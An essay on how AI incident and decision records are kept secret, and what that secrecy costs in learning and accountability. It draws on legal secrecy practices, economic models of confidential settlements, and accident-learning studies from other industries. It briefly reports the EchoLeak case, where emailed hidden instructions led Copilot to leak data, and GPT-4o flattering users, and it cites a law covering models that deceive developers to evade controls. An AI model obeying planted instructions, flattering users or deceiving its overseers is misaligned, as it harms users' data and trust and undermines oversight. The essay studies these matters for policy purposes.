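# Secrecy of AI Incident and Decision Records and Its Cost to Learning

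## AI incident records, decision records and the ways they are kept secret

An AI incident is an event in which the development, testing or use of an AI system led to harm or to a serious breach of the limits set for the system. The company or public body that ran the system usually holds the only full account and decides who else may read it. Everyone else must rely on what it publishes or what journalists can find out, and sometimes has no information at all. The same is true of ordinary decisions that AI systems make about people, such as credit scores. Even when nothing has gone wrong, the person concerned may want to know the reasons for the decision.

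AI developers and regulators are only starting to decide which of their records to open, to whom and how soon, while airlines, hospitals and courts settled these questions long ago. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, looked for guidance in nine American industries, from nuclear power to rail, because nobody had yet widely implemented AI incident reporting.

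### Incidents, near misses and decision records

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue that volunteers and researchers maintain. One of its examples of an incident is the arrest of an innocent person because of a facial recognition system.

A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. *Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Hooey, 2021) recounts the best-known case. In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood air traffic control and narrowly missed a mountain near Dulles airport, outside Washington. The pilots told their company, but there was no channel for warning other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the same mountain, and all 92 people on board died. Near misses are far more common than disasters. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer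 than 1 per cent did major harm, so a collection limited to serious injuries would leave out nearly all the evidence.

A decision record is a stored account of the inputs, output and reasons for one decision that an AI system made or shaped. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated the customer's credit as too weak. The customer wanted to know how the firm had reached that rating, and the dispute reached the EU's highest court (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

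Official definitions of an incident differ on whether harm must have occurred. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, separates "AI incidents", where harm has happened, from "AI hazards", where it might. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions. A "serious incident" under the EU's AI Act also requires actual harm, while California's law on the most capable models extends to cases where a model deceives its developer to get round controls and so raises the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody has been hurt. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents. These differences affect secrecy because a company has no duty to report an event that falls outside the definition.

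### What a full record holds

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, worked out what an investigator would need in order to explain a failure by an AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks on its own with tools such as a web browser. Sidhu and colleagues proposed a report form that covers dates, effects and suspected causes. Between them, a full incident record would hold:

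- the activity log, with the developer's standing instructions to the model, the user's prompts, any web pages or emails that went into the model, its written reasoning, and its answers and actions, all with timestamps;
- the exact version and settings of the system, and a log of recent changes to its training and to the code around it;
- the tools the agent could use, what it did with them and what errors came back;
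- the dates on which the incident began, someone noticed it, and the system returned to normal;
- who suffered harm, of what kind, and how many people;
- the suspected causes, organisational as well as technical, and the repair.

Journalists can usually find out who was harmed, which product was involved and what the company says about it, but the logs and change history stay on the company's servers. Public databases lack these records too, because they draw on news articles and voluntary submissions. Ezell and colleagues found no activity logs, system details or tool information in them. Analysts using the AI Incident Database's method attributed a Korean chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities to "distributional bias", a label that covers many kinds of fault. With fuller records, an analyst might learn something an engineer could act on, such as whether the bias came from poor instructions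 to the people who rated the model's answers.

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI office assistant. An attacker could email a user hidden instructions, and Copilot would give away confidential data without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. The public advisories describe that much, but Ezell and colleagues list other records an investigator would want: the email itself, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning trace, and the documentation of the failed defences and the patch. Without these, an outsider cannot tell whether the model failed to distinguish the hidden command from a user's request, or distinguished the two and complied anyway. An outsider also cannot judge whether the patch was adequate.

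Even a developer with full access to its own records may struggle to explain an incident. After OpenAI released an update in April 2025 that made its GPT-4o model flatter users, the company could only hypothesize that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem. An outsider without the change log could hardly have formed even that hypothesis.

Developers delete some records, or never store them, and so cannot share them even if they are willing to. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored no such data by default.

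### How records stay closed

The simplest way for a company to keep incident findings secret is to share them only with its own staff. Ezell and colleagues observe that developers have poor incentives to share some of what they find. Most complaints also go to companies. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider 81 per cent of the time and a government agency 10 per cent of the time.

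If someone asks for the information, the company can claim it is a trade secret, meaning that it has commercial value because competitors lack it and that the law therefore protects it. Such claims can cover much more than formulas and source code. According to Futurism's *Safety Last*, a parent told US senators in 2025 that Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play characters, had claimed a child's conversations as confidential trade secrets. The Court of Justice limited such claims in the Austrian credit case by ruling that a company claiming trade secrets must give the disputed information to a court or supervisory authority, which then weighs the interests on each side.

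A non-disclosure agreement is a contract that binds a person to keep specified information secret. Employees, contractors and outside testers often sign one before they start work, when no one yet knows what there will be to hide. Ezell and colleagues say that confidentiality agreements can be one of the things that stop a developer from keeping certain logs or showing them to outside investigators.

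Lawsuits force the release of some records, though often only to the other side's lawyers. In the United States, each party can demand relevant documents from its opponent before trial, in a stage called discovery, but a court can issue a protective order that limits who may see them. *Confidential Discovery* (Reagan, 2012), a guide from the federal courts' research and education agency, explains that the party requesting the order must show good cause, meaning a specific and serious injury from disclosure. In large cases, however, judges often issue a blanket order, under which each side marks its own documents confidential. The judge then has to find good cause for a particular document only if somebody challenges the marking.

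A sealed record is a document that a party has filed and the court has closed to the public. Judges usually demand much stronger reasons to seal a record than to issue a protective order, as the US Courts' *Caselaw Study of Discovery Protective Orders* sets out, because they presume that court records are public. Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues (2026), in *[Sealed Document]*, defend that presumption on the ground that access reveals threats to health and safety and lets citizens watch public and private power. But the presumption covers only filed documents. Parties now keep discovery documents themselves, and the public has no right to see those that nobody has filed.

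A secret settlement ends a dispute and forbids the parties to reveal its terms or the facts behind it. Reagan found in *The Hunt for Sealed Settlement Agreements* that American federal courts rarely seal a settlement and that the seal typically hides only the amount. Secret settlements may be more common than this suggests, since parties can also settle by a private contract that no judge reads.

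Compulsory private arbitration keeps disputes out of court. Customers accept terms of use that send any claim to a private arbitrator, whose hearings and files are normally closed. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), a mother using the name Jane Doe said that Character.AI had forced her family into arbitration under a contract that her son had supposedly signed at 15 and that capped the company's liability at $100.

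Finally, a law can keep incident records secret by requiring companies to report incidents to a regulator and forbidding the regulator to pass the reports on. Such reports are confidential, which means the recipient may use them but may not publish them or name their source. Wei and Heim found that most mandatory systems in which companies do the reporting appear to be either open or confidential, and legislators writing AI reporting laws face the same choice.

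One failure can be kept secret in several of these ways in turn. For example, the company says nothing, a victim sues, a protective order covers the documents, and the case settles before any of them reach the court file.

### Learning and accountability

Secrecy can damage learning from others' failures, meaning a change in one organisation's conduct or results that follows from a failure at another. It can also damage accountability, which requires that someone can establish who knew what, and when. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems serve both goals, because the two often call for opposite designs. Companies will not volunteer reports if they expect to be fined, but a regulator cannot impose a fine without knowing the company's name. People who argue for openness tend not to distinguish between the two goals.

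The TWA crash of 1974 led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), whose only purpose is learning. NASA runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, and pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to send it confidential reports since 1976. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes a notice the system issued in 2023 about taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that it would repaint and enlarge the X on a stretch of pavement and move it closer to the runway edge. The change was meant to stop anyone from mistaking the area for one in use, which benefits every airline that uses the airport.

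If an aircraft later had an accident on the same pavement, though, the victims could not learn from NASA's files which airline's pilots had complained about it, or how long before. NASA's staff remove names and companies, send the identifying part of the form back to the reporter and destroy the original, so the public can search only a de-identified report. Reporters also get a safe harbour, a promise that someone who reports in good faith will escape some penalty. The FAA, for example, waives fines and licence suspensions for many inadvertent violations. Hooey, who directed the system, wrote in her slides that it is not an "Accountability / Enforcement System". The loss of accountability is limited, because the programme excludes accidents and crimes, which the ordinary investigators handle.

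Accountability can also come without much learning. The Court of Justice held that the Austrian customer was entitled to an account of which personal data the firm had used and how, and suggested that the firm might explain how far different data would have changed the result. That would help the customer contest the refusal, but another lender with a faulty scoring system would probably learn little from it.

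### Who wants the records

Other developers mainly need to know the cause of an incident and how it was repaired, not the name of the company involved. Regulators need the name and the exact version of the system to order a correction or notice that one firm keeps having the same trouble. Researchers need many records in comparable form, with enough context to tell incidents apart. Ezell and colleagues relay an example in which a coarse classification would file two accidents involving the same autonomous vehicle as the same event, although one followed unexpected braking and the other a misread stop sign.

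People affected by a system want their own records, and they also supply information about incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents. Some harms are too diffuse for a provider to see until someone complains. The wider public has less use for logs, but needs enough information to judge whether a product deserves trust and whether the regulator is doing its job.

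### Reasons for keeping records closed

Privacy is the most obvious reason to keep these records secret, because an activity log may contain someone's medical questions or the contents of an inbox. Removing names gives only partial protection. Sidhu and colleagues point to research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymous data. Security is another reason, because a published account of a working attack also shows others how to repeat it. With ordinary software, the danger largely passes once users install the patch, but Wei and Heim note that failures in an AI model's own behaviour are probabilistic and harder to remove, so there could be reason to withhold details for longer.

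Trade secrets deserve some protection too, since a competitor could learn from a thorough incident report how the developer trained the model. Another reason for confidentiality is to encourage candour. Wei and Heim report that fear of identification and reprisal is a primary reason individuals do not file reports, and that the fear persists even in anonymous systems. Companies may similarly hold back if they expect a lawsuit or a loss of customers.

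These are good reasons to withhold parts of a record, but seldom all of it. For instance, encouraging candour requires protecting the person who reported a fault, but an agency can do that and still publish the fault. Ezell and colleagues propose a similar division for logs, in which the incident report includes redacted versions and the developer keeps the complete ones for investigators who ask.

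### Why arbitration and court settlements are useful comparisons

AI incident reporting is so new that some of the evidence on secrecy has to come from legal disputes. Two sources are court settlements and investor-state arbitration, a procedure in which a foreign investor claims compensation from a government before private arbitrators, whose final decision is called an award. In both, parties choose between a closed record and an open one for reasons similar to an AI company's, and reformers have changed the rules, so researchers can compare disputes before and after the changes. The comparison with AI is limited because both parties to a legal dispute know it exists, whereas the same AI model may fail in many companies' products and harm people who never find out. A near miss has no claimant, so it never becomes a case. Arbitrators and settling parties also decide who owes what to whom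 and need not discover why a machine failed, so their experience is more relevant to accountability than to what engineers could learn.

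## Economic and legal theory of why failures are kept secret

When the two sides of a lawsuit settle, each considers its own costs and benefits. Other people, such as customers who own the same product or a rival firm about to make the same mistake, may have a strong interest in what a trial would have revealed, but they take no part in the negotiation. Most of the theory about secrecy starts from this difference between the interests of the two sides and those of everyone else. Lawyers and economists developed the theory for court cases, but much of it also applies to a developer deciding whether to disclose an AI incident.

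### What the public loses when parties settle

In the early 1980s, settlement was popular with American judges and law schools. The federal courts had just made it an official purpose of pre-trial meetings, and Harvard's president, Derek Bok, wanted law students to learn how to reconcile opponents as well as fight them. In *Against Settlement*, Fiss (1984) argued that courts should neither encourage nor praise settlement, which he compared to plea bargaining.

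Fiss had four objections to settlement. A poor plaintiff may accept too little because they need the money at once or cannot afford to continue the case. The person who signs for an organisation may not represent its members. For example, a chief executive might settle to avoid embarrassing disclosures about their own management, even if those disclosures would benefit shareholders. A judge who later has to enforce or revise the deal has no findings of fact to work from, because there was no trial. Finally, courts exist to interpret the law and give effect to public values, and they can only do so when somebody brings them a case and sees it through. Fiss concluded that when parties settle, society gets less than it seems to, "for a price it does not know it is paying".

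Fiss also rejected the compromise of settling routine cases and trying the important ones, because he thought nobody could reliably tell them apart in advance. In *The Public Value of Settlement*, Issacharoff and Klonoff defended settlement against Fiss, arguing that it compensates many people and deters misconduct.

Fiss's essay has little about secrecy, although *Against Secrecy* (Hafner-Burton, Puig and Victor, 2017), which applies his argument to investor-state arbitration, credits him with raising the alarm about a lack of transparency. Most of his objections would apply equally to a settlement published in full. Publishing the terms of a settlement over an AI incident would reveal what the company paid, but not why the system failed, unless somebody had investigated and written down the findings.

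Shavell (1997), in *The Fundamental Divergence Between the Private and the Social Motive*, argued that someone deciding whether to sue, settle or go to trial ignores the legal costs that the decision imposes on others, which can lead to too much litigation. They also ignore the benefits to others, chiefly that the threat of a lawsuit makes people and firms more careful, which can lead to too little. Because these effects work in opposite directions, we cannot tell from the general theory whether too many cases settle. Spier (1997), in *A Note on the Divergence between the Private and the Social Motive*, built a model in which too many do. Only the injurer knows whether it took proper care, and the victim sometimes asks for less to avoid a trial.

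### What silence is worth to each side

A dangerous chemical escaped from a Xerox plant in New York State and contaminated a private well. Xerox told residents about the leak and assured them that it posed no long-term health risk. Two families later sued, alleging that discharges from the plant had caused several illnesses, including a rare cancer in a teenage girl. In 1988 Xerox paid them about $4.75 million and relocated them, without admitting liability. The judge sealed the court records and forbade both sides to discuss the matter publicly.

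Daughety and Reinganum (1999), in *Hush money*, model why a firm would pay for silence. In the model, a firm has harmed one person, who sues, and may have harmed a second, who so far blames bad luck. The firm knows how culpable it is for the first harm and whether the second victim exists, while the plaintiff can only estimate the probabilities. The plaintiff names one price for an open settlement and another for a confidential one, and the firm accepts one of them or goes to trial. A trial always alerts the second victim, an open settlement is less likely to, and a confidential one is less likely still. A second victim who finds out will sue.

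The firm therefore counts the expected cost of a second lawsuit as part of the cost of each settlement. Suppose, with invented figures, that a second suit would cost the firm 100, and that the second victim has a 50% chance of finding out and suing after an open settlement and a 10% chance after a confidential one. The expected future cost is then 50 with an open settlement and 10 with a confidential one, so the firm would pay up to 40 more for confidentiality, but nothing extra if there were no second victim.

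For some values of the probabilities, every firm with a second victim settles confidentially. Firms without a second victim settle openly if they are highly culpable and otherwise go to trial. In that case, a plaintiff can infer from a firm's acceptance of a confidential settlement that the firm has harmed someone else, but the plaintiff has agreed not to tell that person.

The hush money has three sources. Confidentiality usually leads to fewer trials, and the two sides share the savings in legal costs. Offering two prices also helps the plaintiff tell firms apart and charge more to those with more to lose. The rest comes at the expense of the second victim, who is now less likely to sue.

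The option to settle confidentially always benefits the first plaintiff and harms the second. It can also leave the average plaintiff better off and the firm worse off, because it strengthens the first plaintiff's bargaining position. When the average plaintiff gains, the first could in principle compensate the second and still come out ahead, but the second does not know to ask for compensation.

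The effect on safety also varies. If the plaintiff thinks the firm is fairly likely to be highly culpable, confidentiality can reduce what a culpable firm expects to pay, which weakens its incentive to take care. If the plaintiff thinks this is fairly unlikely, confidentiality can have the opposite effect. In other cases it makes no difference. Daughety and Reinganum therefore opposed a uniform ban and preferred that judges decide case by case. Confidentiality is easiest to justify when the average plaintiff gains, the firm is indifferent and the level of care stays the same.

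The model has two limitations that matter for AI. It leaves out any danger that continues after the settlement, but a faulty AI system may still be running when the parties sign. It also assumes that the firm's culpability towards one victim reveals little about its culpability towards the next. That may be reasonable for a chemical leak and a variety of illnesses, but the economists gave a plane crash as a counterexample, since proof in one passenger's case largely proves the others. A defect in a widely used AI model would often be more like the crash. *Informational externalities in settlement bargaining* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2002) analyses such cases, where a later victim can learn something about the firm's culpability from how the first suit ended. The first plaintiff can again demand money from the firm for controlling that information.

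### How secret settlements affect spending on safety

*Hush money* treats the product as fixed, while *Secrecy and Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2005) lets the firm decide whether to make it safer. A monopolist sells a product in two periods. It buys a production technology without knowing how safe the product will be, then learns from complaints how often customers get hurt. Before the second period, it can keep the technology or pay for a new one, which might be better or worse. New customers also know the firm's safety record if it has committed to openness, but not under confidentiality, because everyone who settled has agreed to keep quiet.

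Secrecy also weakens lawsuits in this model. Injured customers cannot share evidence, so fewer of them can prove that the product caused their injuries. The firm replaces its technology if the probability that a customer uses the product safely is below

*average safety of a new technology − (replacement cost per customer ÷ total loss per injury)*.

The total loss is the harm plus the expected cost to both sides of negotiating a settlement. Compensation does not appear separately, because customers who expect less of it will pay less for the product.

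In an invented example, a new technology is safe for 90 per cent of customers on average and costs 10 per customer. An injury does 100 of harm, and settling a provable claim costs the two sides 50 in total. If 80 per cent of injured customers can prove their claims under openness, the total loss averages 140 per injury, and the firm replaces any technology that is less than about 82.9 per cent safe. If only 20 per cent can prove their claims under secrecy, the loss averages 110 and the threshold drops to about 80.9 per cent. An open firm would therefore replace a technology that is 82 per cent safe, while a secretive firm would keep it.

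Secrecy also reduces safety through prices. A firm with a safe product wants to charge more for it, but customers cannot check its record and know that a firm with a dangerous product would like to charge the same. They protect themselves by buying less often at high prices, so the safest products lose the most sales. This lowers the average safety of the products sold, even if secrecy does not weaken lawsuits. Average safety can even fall from the model's first period to its second, although the average technology improves. In another version of the model, safer firms would lose too much from falling sales if they charged more, so all firms that keep their technology charge the same price. Secretive firms then keep even worse technology.

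Lower safety is not necessarily bad for society in this model. If the product can hurt only its buyers, the firm bears the full cost of injuries, partly in compensation and partly in lower prices. It therefore replaces its technology when the benefit justifies the cost, under either regime. Confidentiality can then raise welfare if the savings on settlements and new technology exceed the loss from customers' wariness. This requires secrecy to be quite effective at weakening lawsuits, and customers to know that the firm is secretive and pay less as a result.

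The conclusion changes when the product can also hurt bystanders. They cannot pay less for a dangerous product, so the firm ignores part of their losses and replaces its technology too rarely under both secrecy and openness. Bystanders usually do better under openness. But when secrecy hardly weakens lawsuits, they can do better under secrecy, because wary customers buy less and fewer bystanders are exposed to the product. Daughety and Reinganum thought it unlikely that confidentiality would leave everyone better off once bystanders were included. Many people affected by AI decisions are in the bystanders' position. The Austrian phone customer, for instance, had not bought the credit assessment and could not have demanded a discount for a bad one.

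### Why outsiders do not read silence as bad news

Economists have a well-known argument that firms will disclose their failures without a law requiring it if customers distrust secretive firms. Suppose everyone knows that three firms each had one incident last year, and that the damage was 1, 5 and 9, but not which firm had which. If all three stay silent, customers assume the average, 5, for each of them. The firm with damage of 1 will publish its report to show that it did better. Customers now assume an average of 7 for the other two, so the firm with damage of 5 publishes as well. Customers can then infer that the remaining firm had damage of 9, even if it stays silent.

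The argument fails when outsiders do not know that an incident happened. Suppose 50 of 1,000 developers each had an incident that nobody outside noticed. If all 1,000 stay silent, a customer who knows these totals would put the chance that any given developer had an incident at 5 per cent. A developer that publishes its incident raises that to 100 per cent. Customers cannot treat silence as a sign of an incident, because the 950 developers with nothing to report are silent too.

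The 950 could announce that they had no incidents, but so could the other 50, and customers could not tell who was lying. To be believed, a firm would need an outside auditor with access to its records. Firms sometimes pay for such proof. In the 1960s and 1970s, General Electric promised early buyers of its turbine generators the benefit of any later price cuts, and hired an accounting firm to verify that it kept its word. In *Secrecy and Safety*, a firm would pay for an auditor if secrecy did little to weaken lawsuits, because customers buy more from a firm they trust. It would pay less as secrecy became more effective, and might pay nothing. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2008) found that when disclosure is costly, a firm may inefficiently use a high price to signal safety instead of disclosing it.

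The customers modelled in *Secrecy and Safety* assume that any firm without an auditor is secretive, but real customers may not think about it at all. Daughety and Reinganum acknowledged in 2005 that few firms, if any, had committed to openness and that most consumers were only beginning to realise how common confidential settlements were. They expected growing awareness to push firms towards openness. For AI, near misses are the hardest case because they often leave no outward sign.

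### A worked example

Suppose one of ten AI developers has an incident and finds the cause (all figures here are invented). Publishing the explanation would cost it 6 in lost customers, legal claims and staff time. Each of its nine rivals would save 1 by avoiding the same fault. Society would gain 9 − 6 = 3, but the developer would lose 6, so it stays silent. The rivals could together afford to pay it 6, but they do not know the incident happened, and each would prefer to let the other eight pay.

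Now suppose the government sets up a reporting system and must choose between confidentiality and publicity. With confidential reports, developers report 80 per cent of incidents. The regulator can issue only general warnings that do not reveal the source, so each lesson is worth 5 to the other developers instead of 9. The average value per incident is 0.8 × 5 = 4.0. With publicity, each reported incident is worth the full 9, but developers may report fewer of them. Publicity is better only if they report more than 4 ÷ 9, or about 44 per cent, of incidents. It yields 5.4 per incident if they report 60 per cent and 2.7 if they report 30 per cent.

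This threshold depends on how good the regulator's warnings are. If the regulator learned to write de-identified reports worth 7, confidentiality would yield 5.6, and publicity would need a reporting rate above 62 per cent to do better. Any real comparison therefore needs measured reporting rates, which are easier to get in aviation and medicine than in AI.

The comparison also counts only the value of the lessons, not the developer's cost of 6. Much of that cost may be money moving from one party to another. Compensation goes to the victims, and customers who leave take their money to a competitor that may be safer. Staff time, however, is a loss to society. If the whole 6 were such a loss, publicity would be worth at most 3 per incident and would be worse than a costless confidential system at any reporting rate. A company that opposes publication because of the cost should therefore explain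 what the cost consists of.

Publicizing AI failures may deter carelessness and so reduce the number of incidents, but it may also lead developers to investigate less and keep fewer logs. It can help victims get redress by showing them that they have a claim, but other people may misuse the published details.

### The case for confidentiality

Arthur Miller, a Harvard law professor, made one of the best-known defences of court secrecy in 1991. *The Case Against Secret Settlements* (Zitrin, 1999) summarises it in order to attack it. Miller argued that people do not give up their privacy by entering a courthouse, especially as defendants do not choose to be there, and that a plaintiff should not be able to expose someone's private affairs just by paying a filing fee. He also argued that publicity may attract weak copycat lawsuits, and that the evidence of secrecy hiding public dangers consisted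 mostly of anecdotes, several of them doubtful.

Zitrin answered that hundreds of similar claims about one product are more than anecdotes, and that it is a stretch to attribute intensely personal feelings to a corporation. His second point addresses the privacy of companies but not of individuals. Victims may also want confidentiality, particularly if the file contains their medical history or, in a chatbot case, a child's conversations.

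Defenders also argue that confidentiality makes cases easier to settle, so victims receive money sooner and avoid the risk of losing at trial. Zitrin replied that nobody had shown settlement to be harder without secrecy, and that the states with the strictest limits on secrecy showed no sign of a court backlog. But Zitrin did not count settlements, and conceded that such limits might lead to somewhat fewer of them. The theory supports the defenders, since in *Hush money* a ban on confidentiality leads to more trials under most conditions. Moss, in *Illuminating secrecy*, complained that most analyses of confidentiality gave only shallow treatment to its effect on the incentive to settle.

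Confidentiality can also encourage candour. American courts generally do not admit settlement offers as evidence. Daughety and Reinganum (1995), in *Keeping Society in the Dark*, modelled a court that could see the plaintiff's earlier demand, and found that more cases would go to trial. People negotiate differently when a judge may later read what they proposed. An engineer writing an incident report may likewise leave out an embarrassing guess about the cause if the report could turn up in a lawsuit, and that guess may be what other engineers most need. The legal scholar Christopher Morten points out that a regulator that publishes a firm's safety secrets risks angering the firm, weakening incentives across the industry and perhaps breaking trade secrecy law. If the regulator keeps them secret, the public goes without important technical information.

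Security may be the strongest argument for keeping AI failures secret. If attackers in the worked example used each published report to do damage of 4, the value of publishing a report would fall from 9 to 5. Publication would then be better than confidentiality only if developers still reported more than 80 per cent of incidents. A regulator could avoid much of that damage by withholding the attack instructions while publishing which products were vulnerable and whether a fix exists.

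## Studies of accidents and confidential reporting in other industries

The worked example of the ten AI developers rests on the assumptions that rivals gain from a published failure and that developers may report more incidents if the reports stay confidential. Researchers have looked for gains to rivals in airlines, railways, banks and rocket launches. The best evidence on confidentiality comes from aviation, where governments have promised pilots and air traffic controllers confidentiality and then counted the reports.

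### Why visible failures matter

Organisations mostly see each other's successes. Denrell (2003) pointed out that only surviving firms can be observed, and that books and the business press concentrate on the successful ones. Suppose 100 firms take the same risky shortcut, and 40 do unusually well while 60 fail unnoticed. A manager who sees only the 40 will think the shortcut is a good idea. Secrecy about AI incidents could similarly mislead developers when they decide, for example, how much freedom to give an agent.

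A firm can know about a danger and still not act. *Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors*, a review of the research, treats opportunity as only one of three conditions for learning, alongside motivation and ability. After an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators found that British Airways, which also flew Concordes, had recommended changes to the plane's water deflector in 1995. Air France had not made them. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) uses this case to show that airlines learn unevenly even in a heavily regulated industry.

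### Airline accidents

Haunschild and Sullivan used the public database of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The database listed 1,346 accidents and incidents at 310 US airlines between 1983 and 1997. The average rate was about four per 100,000 departures. They asked which airlines' rates fell after earlier accidents and incidents, adjusting for airline size, age, profits and the severity of past events.

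They were mainly interested in causes. They sorted these into 23 categories, such as pilot error and maintenance error, and gave each airline a score for how varied its causes had been over the previous three years, with recent years counting for more. The basic formula is

*variety = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ*,

where pᵢ is the share of causes that fall in category i. An accident with one cause scores 0, and an accident with four different causes scores 1.39.

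Haunschild and Sullivan found that airlines whose past accidents and incidents had more varied causes had fewer of them later. One standard deviation more variety in the causes of single events was associated with 0.88 fewer events per 100,000 departures, and one standard deviation more variety in causes across an airline's events was associated with 1.66 fewer. They think that varied causes force an airline to look beyond the pilot. An airline executive gave them the example of a pilot who took off without de-icing the plane and had an accident. Within a year, a maintenance crew at the same airline forgot to replace the drive covers on another plane's engines, and both engines lost oil in flight. The two events seemed unrelated until the airline realised that it had pressed everyone to get flights away on time. Nobody could have found that connection in a list of accidents that left out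 the causes.

Besides an airline's own accidents, Haunschild and Sullivan studied the experience of others, which they measured by the total miles the whole industry had flown. This made no detectable difference across all airlines together or among "specialists" such as Southwest, which flew only one type of plane, but it did among "generalists", which flew many types. For generalists, their estimate implies that each doubling of the industry's total mileage was associated with about two fewer events per 100,000 departures, compared with the group's average of 2.8.

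That effect is too large to attribute to reading about other airlines' crashes. Haunschild and Sullivan acknowledge that the measure also captures improvements in technology and regulation as the miles accumulated. They suggest that generalists may benefit more because regulators press them harder and because they are more likely to have departments that analyse industry data. So the study gives good reason to record causes in detail, but it is weak evidence about learning from others' failures.

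### Railways, banks and rockets

Dahlin and Baum (2007), in *Aspiration performance and railroads' patterns of learning from train wrecks and crashes*, analysed the accident costs of the largest American freight railways from 1975 to 2001. A railway learned relatively more from its own operations and accidents when its accident rate was close to the level it aspired to. As the rate moved away from that level, the railway benefited less from its own experience and more from that of other railways. If AI developers learn in a similar way, published incident reports would be most useful to a developer whose own safety record has just fallen short of its target.

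Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, studied how American banks' chances of survival changed after other banks and savings institutions failed or nearly failed. Banks learned more from nearby institutions' troubles than from distant ones'. They also learned more from other banks' near-failures than from their failures, perhaps because a bank that recovers also shows others how to recover. An AI developer that publishes only its serious incidents might therefore leave out the more instructive cases.

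*Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010), a study of rocket launches, concluded that launch organisations learn more effectively from failures than from successes. According to *Making the Most of Failure* in strategy+business, the study used more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. It estimated that after a year organisations kept 89 per cent of what they had learned from failures, but only 34 per cent of what they had learned from successes. These percentages come from a statistical model of later launches, not from tests of what engineers remembered. They also describe learning from failure in general and do not show how much rivals gained from one another's failures.

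The launch study also describes a near miss that NASA barely investigated. In 2002 the space shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of foam insulation during launch but completed its mission. A few months later the same kind of event destroyed Columbia and killed its crew of seven. NASA's investigators then went through 30,000 documents, held more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. NASA had known about the foam loss on Atlantis but had classed the flight as a success, so secrecy was not the obstacle to learning from it.

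The failures in all four industries were largely public. The NTSB publishes reports on airline accidents, American railways must report serious accidents to a regulator that publishes the data, and a bank's closure is public knowledge. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) describes launch failures as "high profile and hard to conceal". None of the four studies compares failures that competitors could read about with failures that stayed secret, so they can suggest that openness helps organizations learn, but not how much learning is lost to secrecy.

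### A statistical flaw in the research

Much of this research may also exaggerate how much anyone learned. Researchers usually predict whether an organisation's next attempt will fail from its running totals of past successes and failures. If a higher total of failures goes with fewer failures later, they conclude that the organisation has learned. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, applied this method to random data, in which no learning could have occurred, and still found strong evidence of learning.

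The problem comes from how the totals of past successes and failures grow. It would appear even in a hospital where every operation had the same 1 per cent chance of failing, regardless of what happened before. The operations after the hospital's third failure, up to and including its fourth, are by definition a run of successes followed by one failure, and that failure comes when the total of past successes is at its highest. The same happens between the fourth failure and the fifth. The model therefore associates past successes with a higher risk of failure. It offsets this by associating past failures with a lower risk, which looks like learning.

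Running totals drift upwards without settling around an average, which also makes the standard tests of significance unreliable. The tests should give false positives 5 per cent of the time, but they gave them far more often in Bennett and Snyder's random data.

Bennett and Snyder then studied American liver transplants. Under the usual method, hospitals appeared to learn from patients who died within a day of surgery. But when the researchers replaced the real outcomes with random ones, the apparent learning was about twice as large. They also checked whether a death changed the outcome of the hospital's next transplant, a simpler method that avoids both problems. Across more than 111,000 transplants, the next patient's risk of dying if anything rose, by about 0.7 percentage points from a base of roughly 1.2 per cent, though the estimate is imprecise. Earlier deaths made no clear difference.

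The paper won its journal's best-paper award nine years later, and the judges said the flaw had shaped "an entire literature's conclusions", according to the Academy of Management's *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026* (2026). Bennett and Snyder list the airline, railway and launch studies among those that used similar methods, but they did not rerun those studies and warn that differences in detail may have protected some of the results. The launch study looks the most vulnerable, because it used running totals of both successes and failures. The airline study is probably safer, since its main result depends on the variety of causes and it counted only the previous three years.

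Fieldwork is less encouraging than the statistics. Bennett and Snyder cite a study of hospital nurses by Anita Tucker and Amy Edmondson, who found that hospitals were not learning from the problems their staff met every day. Edmondson also asked executives what share of their organisations' failures deserved blame. They typically said 2 to 5 per cent, but said that 70 to 90 per cent were treated as blameworthy. Edmondson wrote that many failures go unreported as a result.

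Firms do seem to learn something from other firms' failures. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Businesses can benefit from failure* (2000) describes an earlier review of about 50 failures and near-failures in the histories of 33 industries, which found that other firms sometimes learned from these events. The later *No Firm Is an Island* examined large airlines around the world from 1981 to 2011 and found that their rates of learning from failure depended on the strength and activity of the bodies monitoring the industry. A regulator or investigator that follows up a failure may therefore matter as much as publication. But nobody has a reliable figure for how much one firm gains from reading about another's failure, and the 9 used in the worked example could be far too high.

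### How NASA's reporting system works

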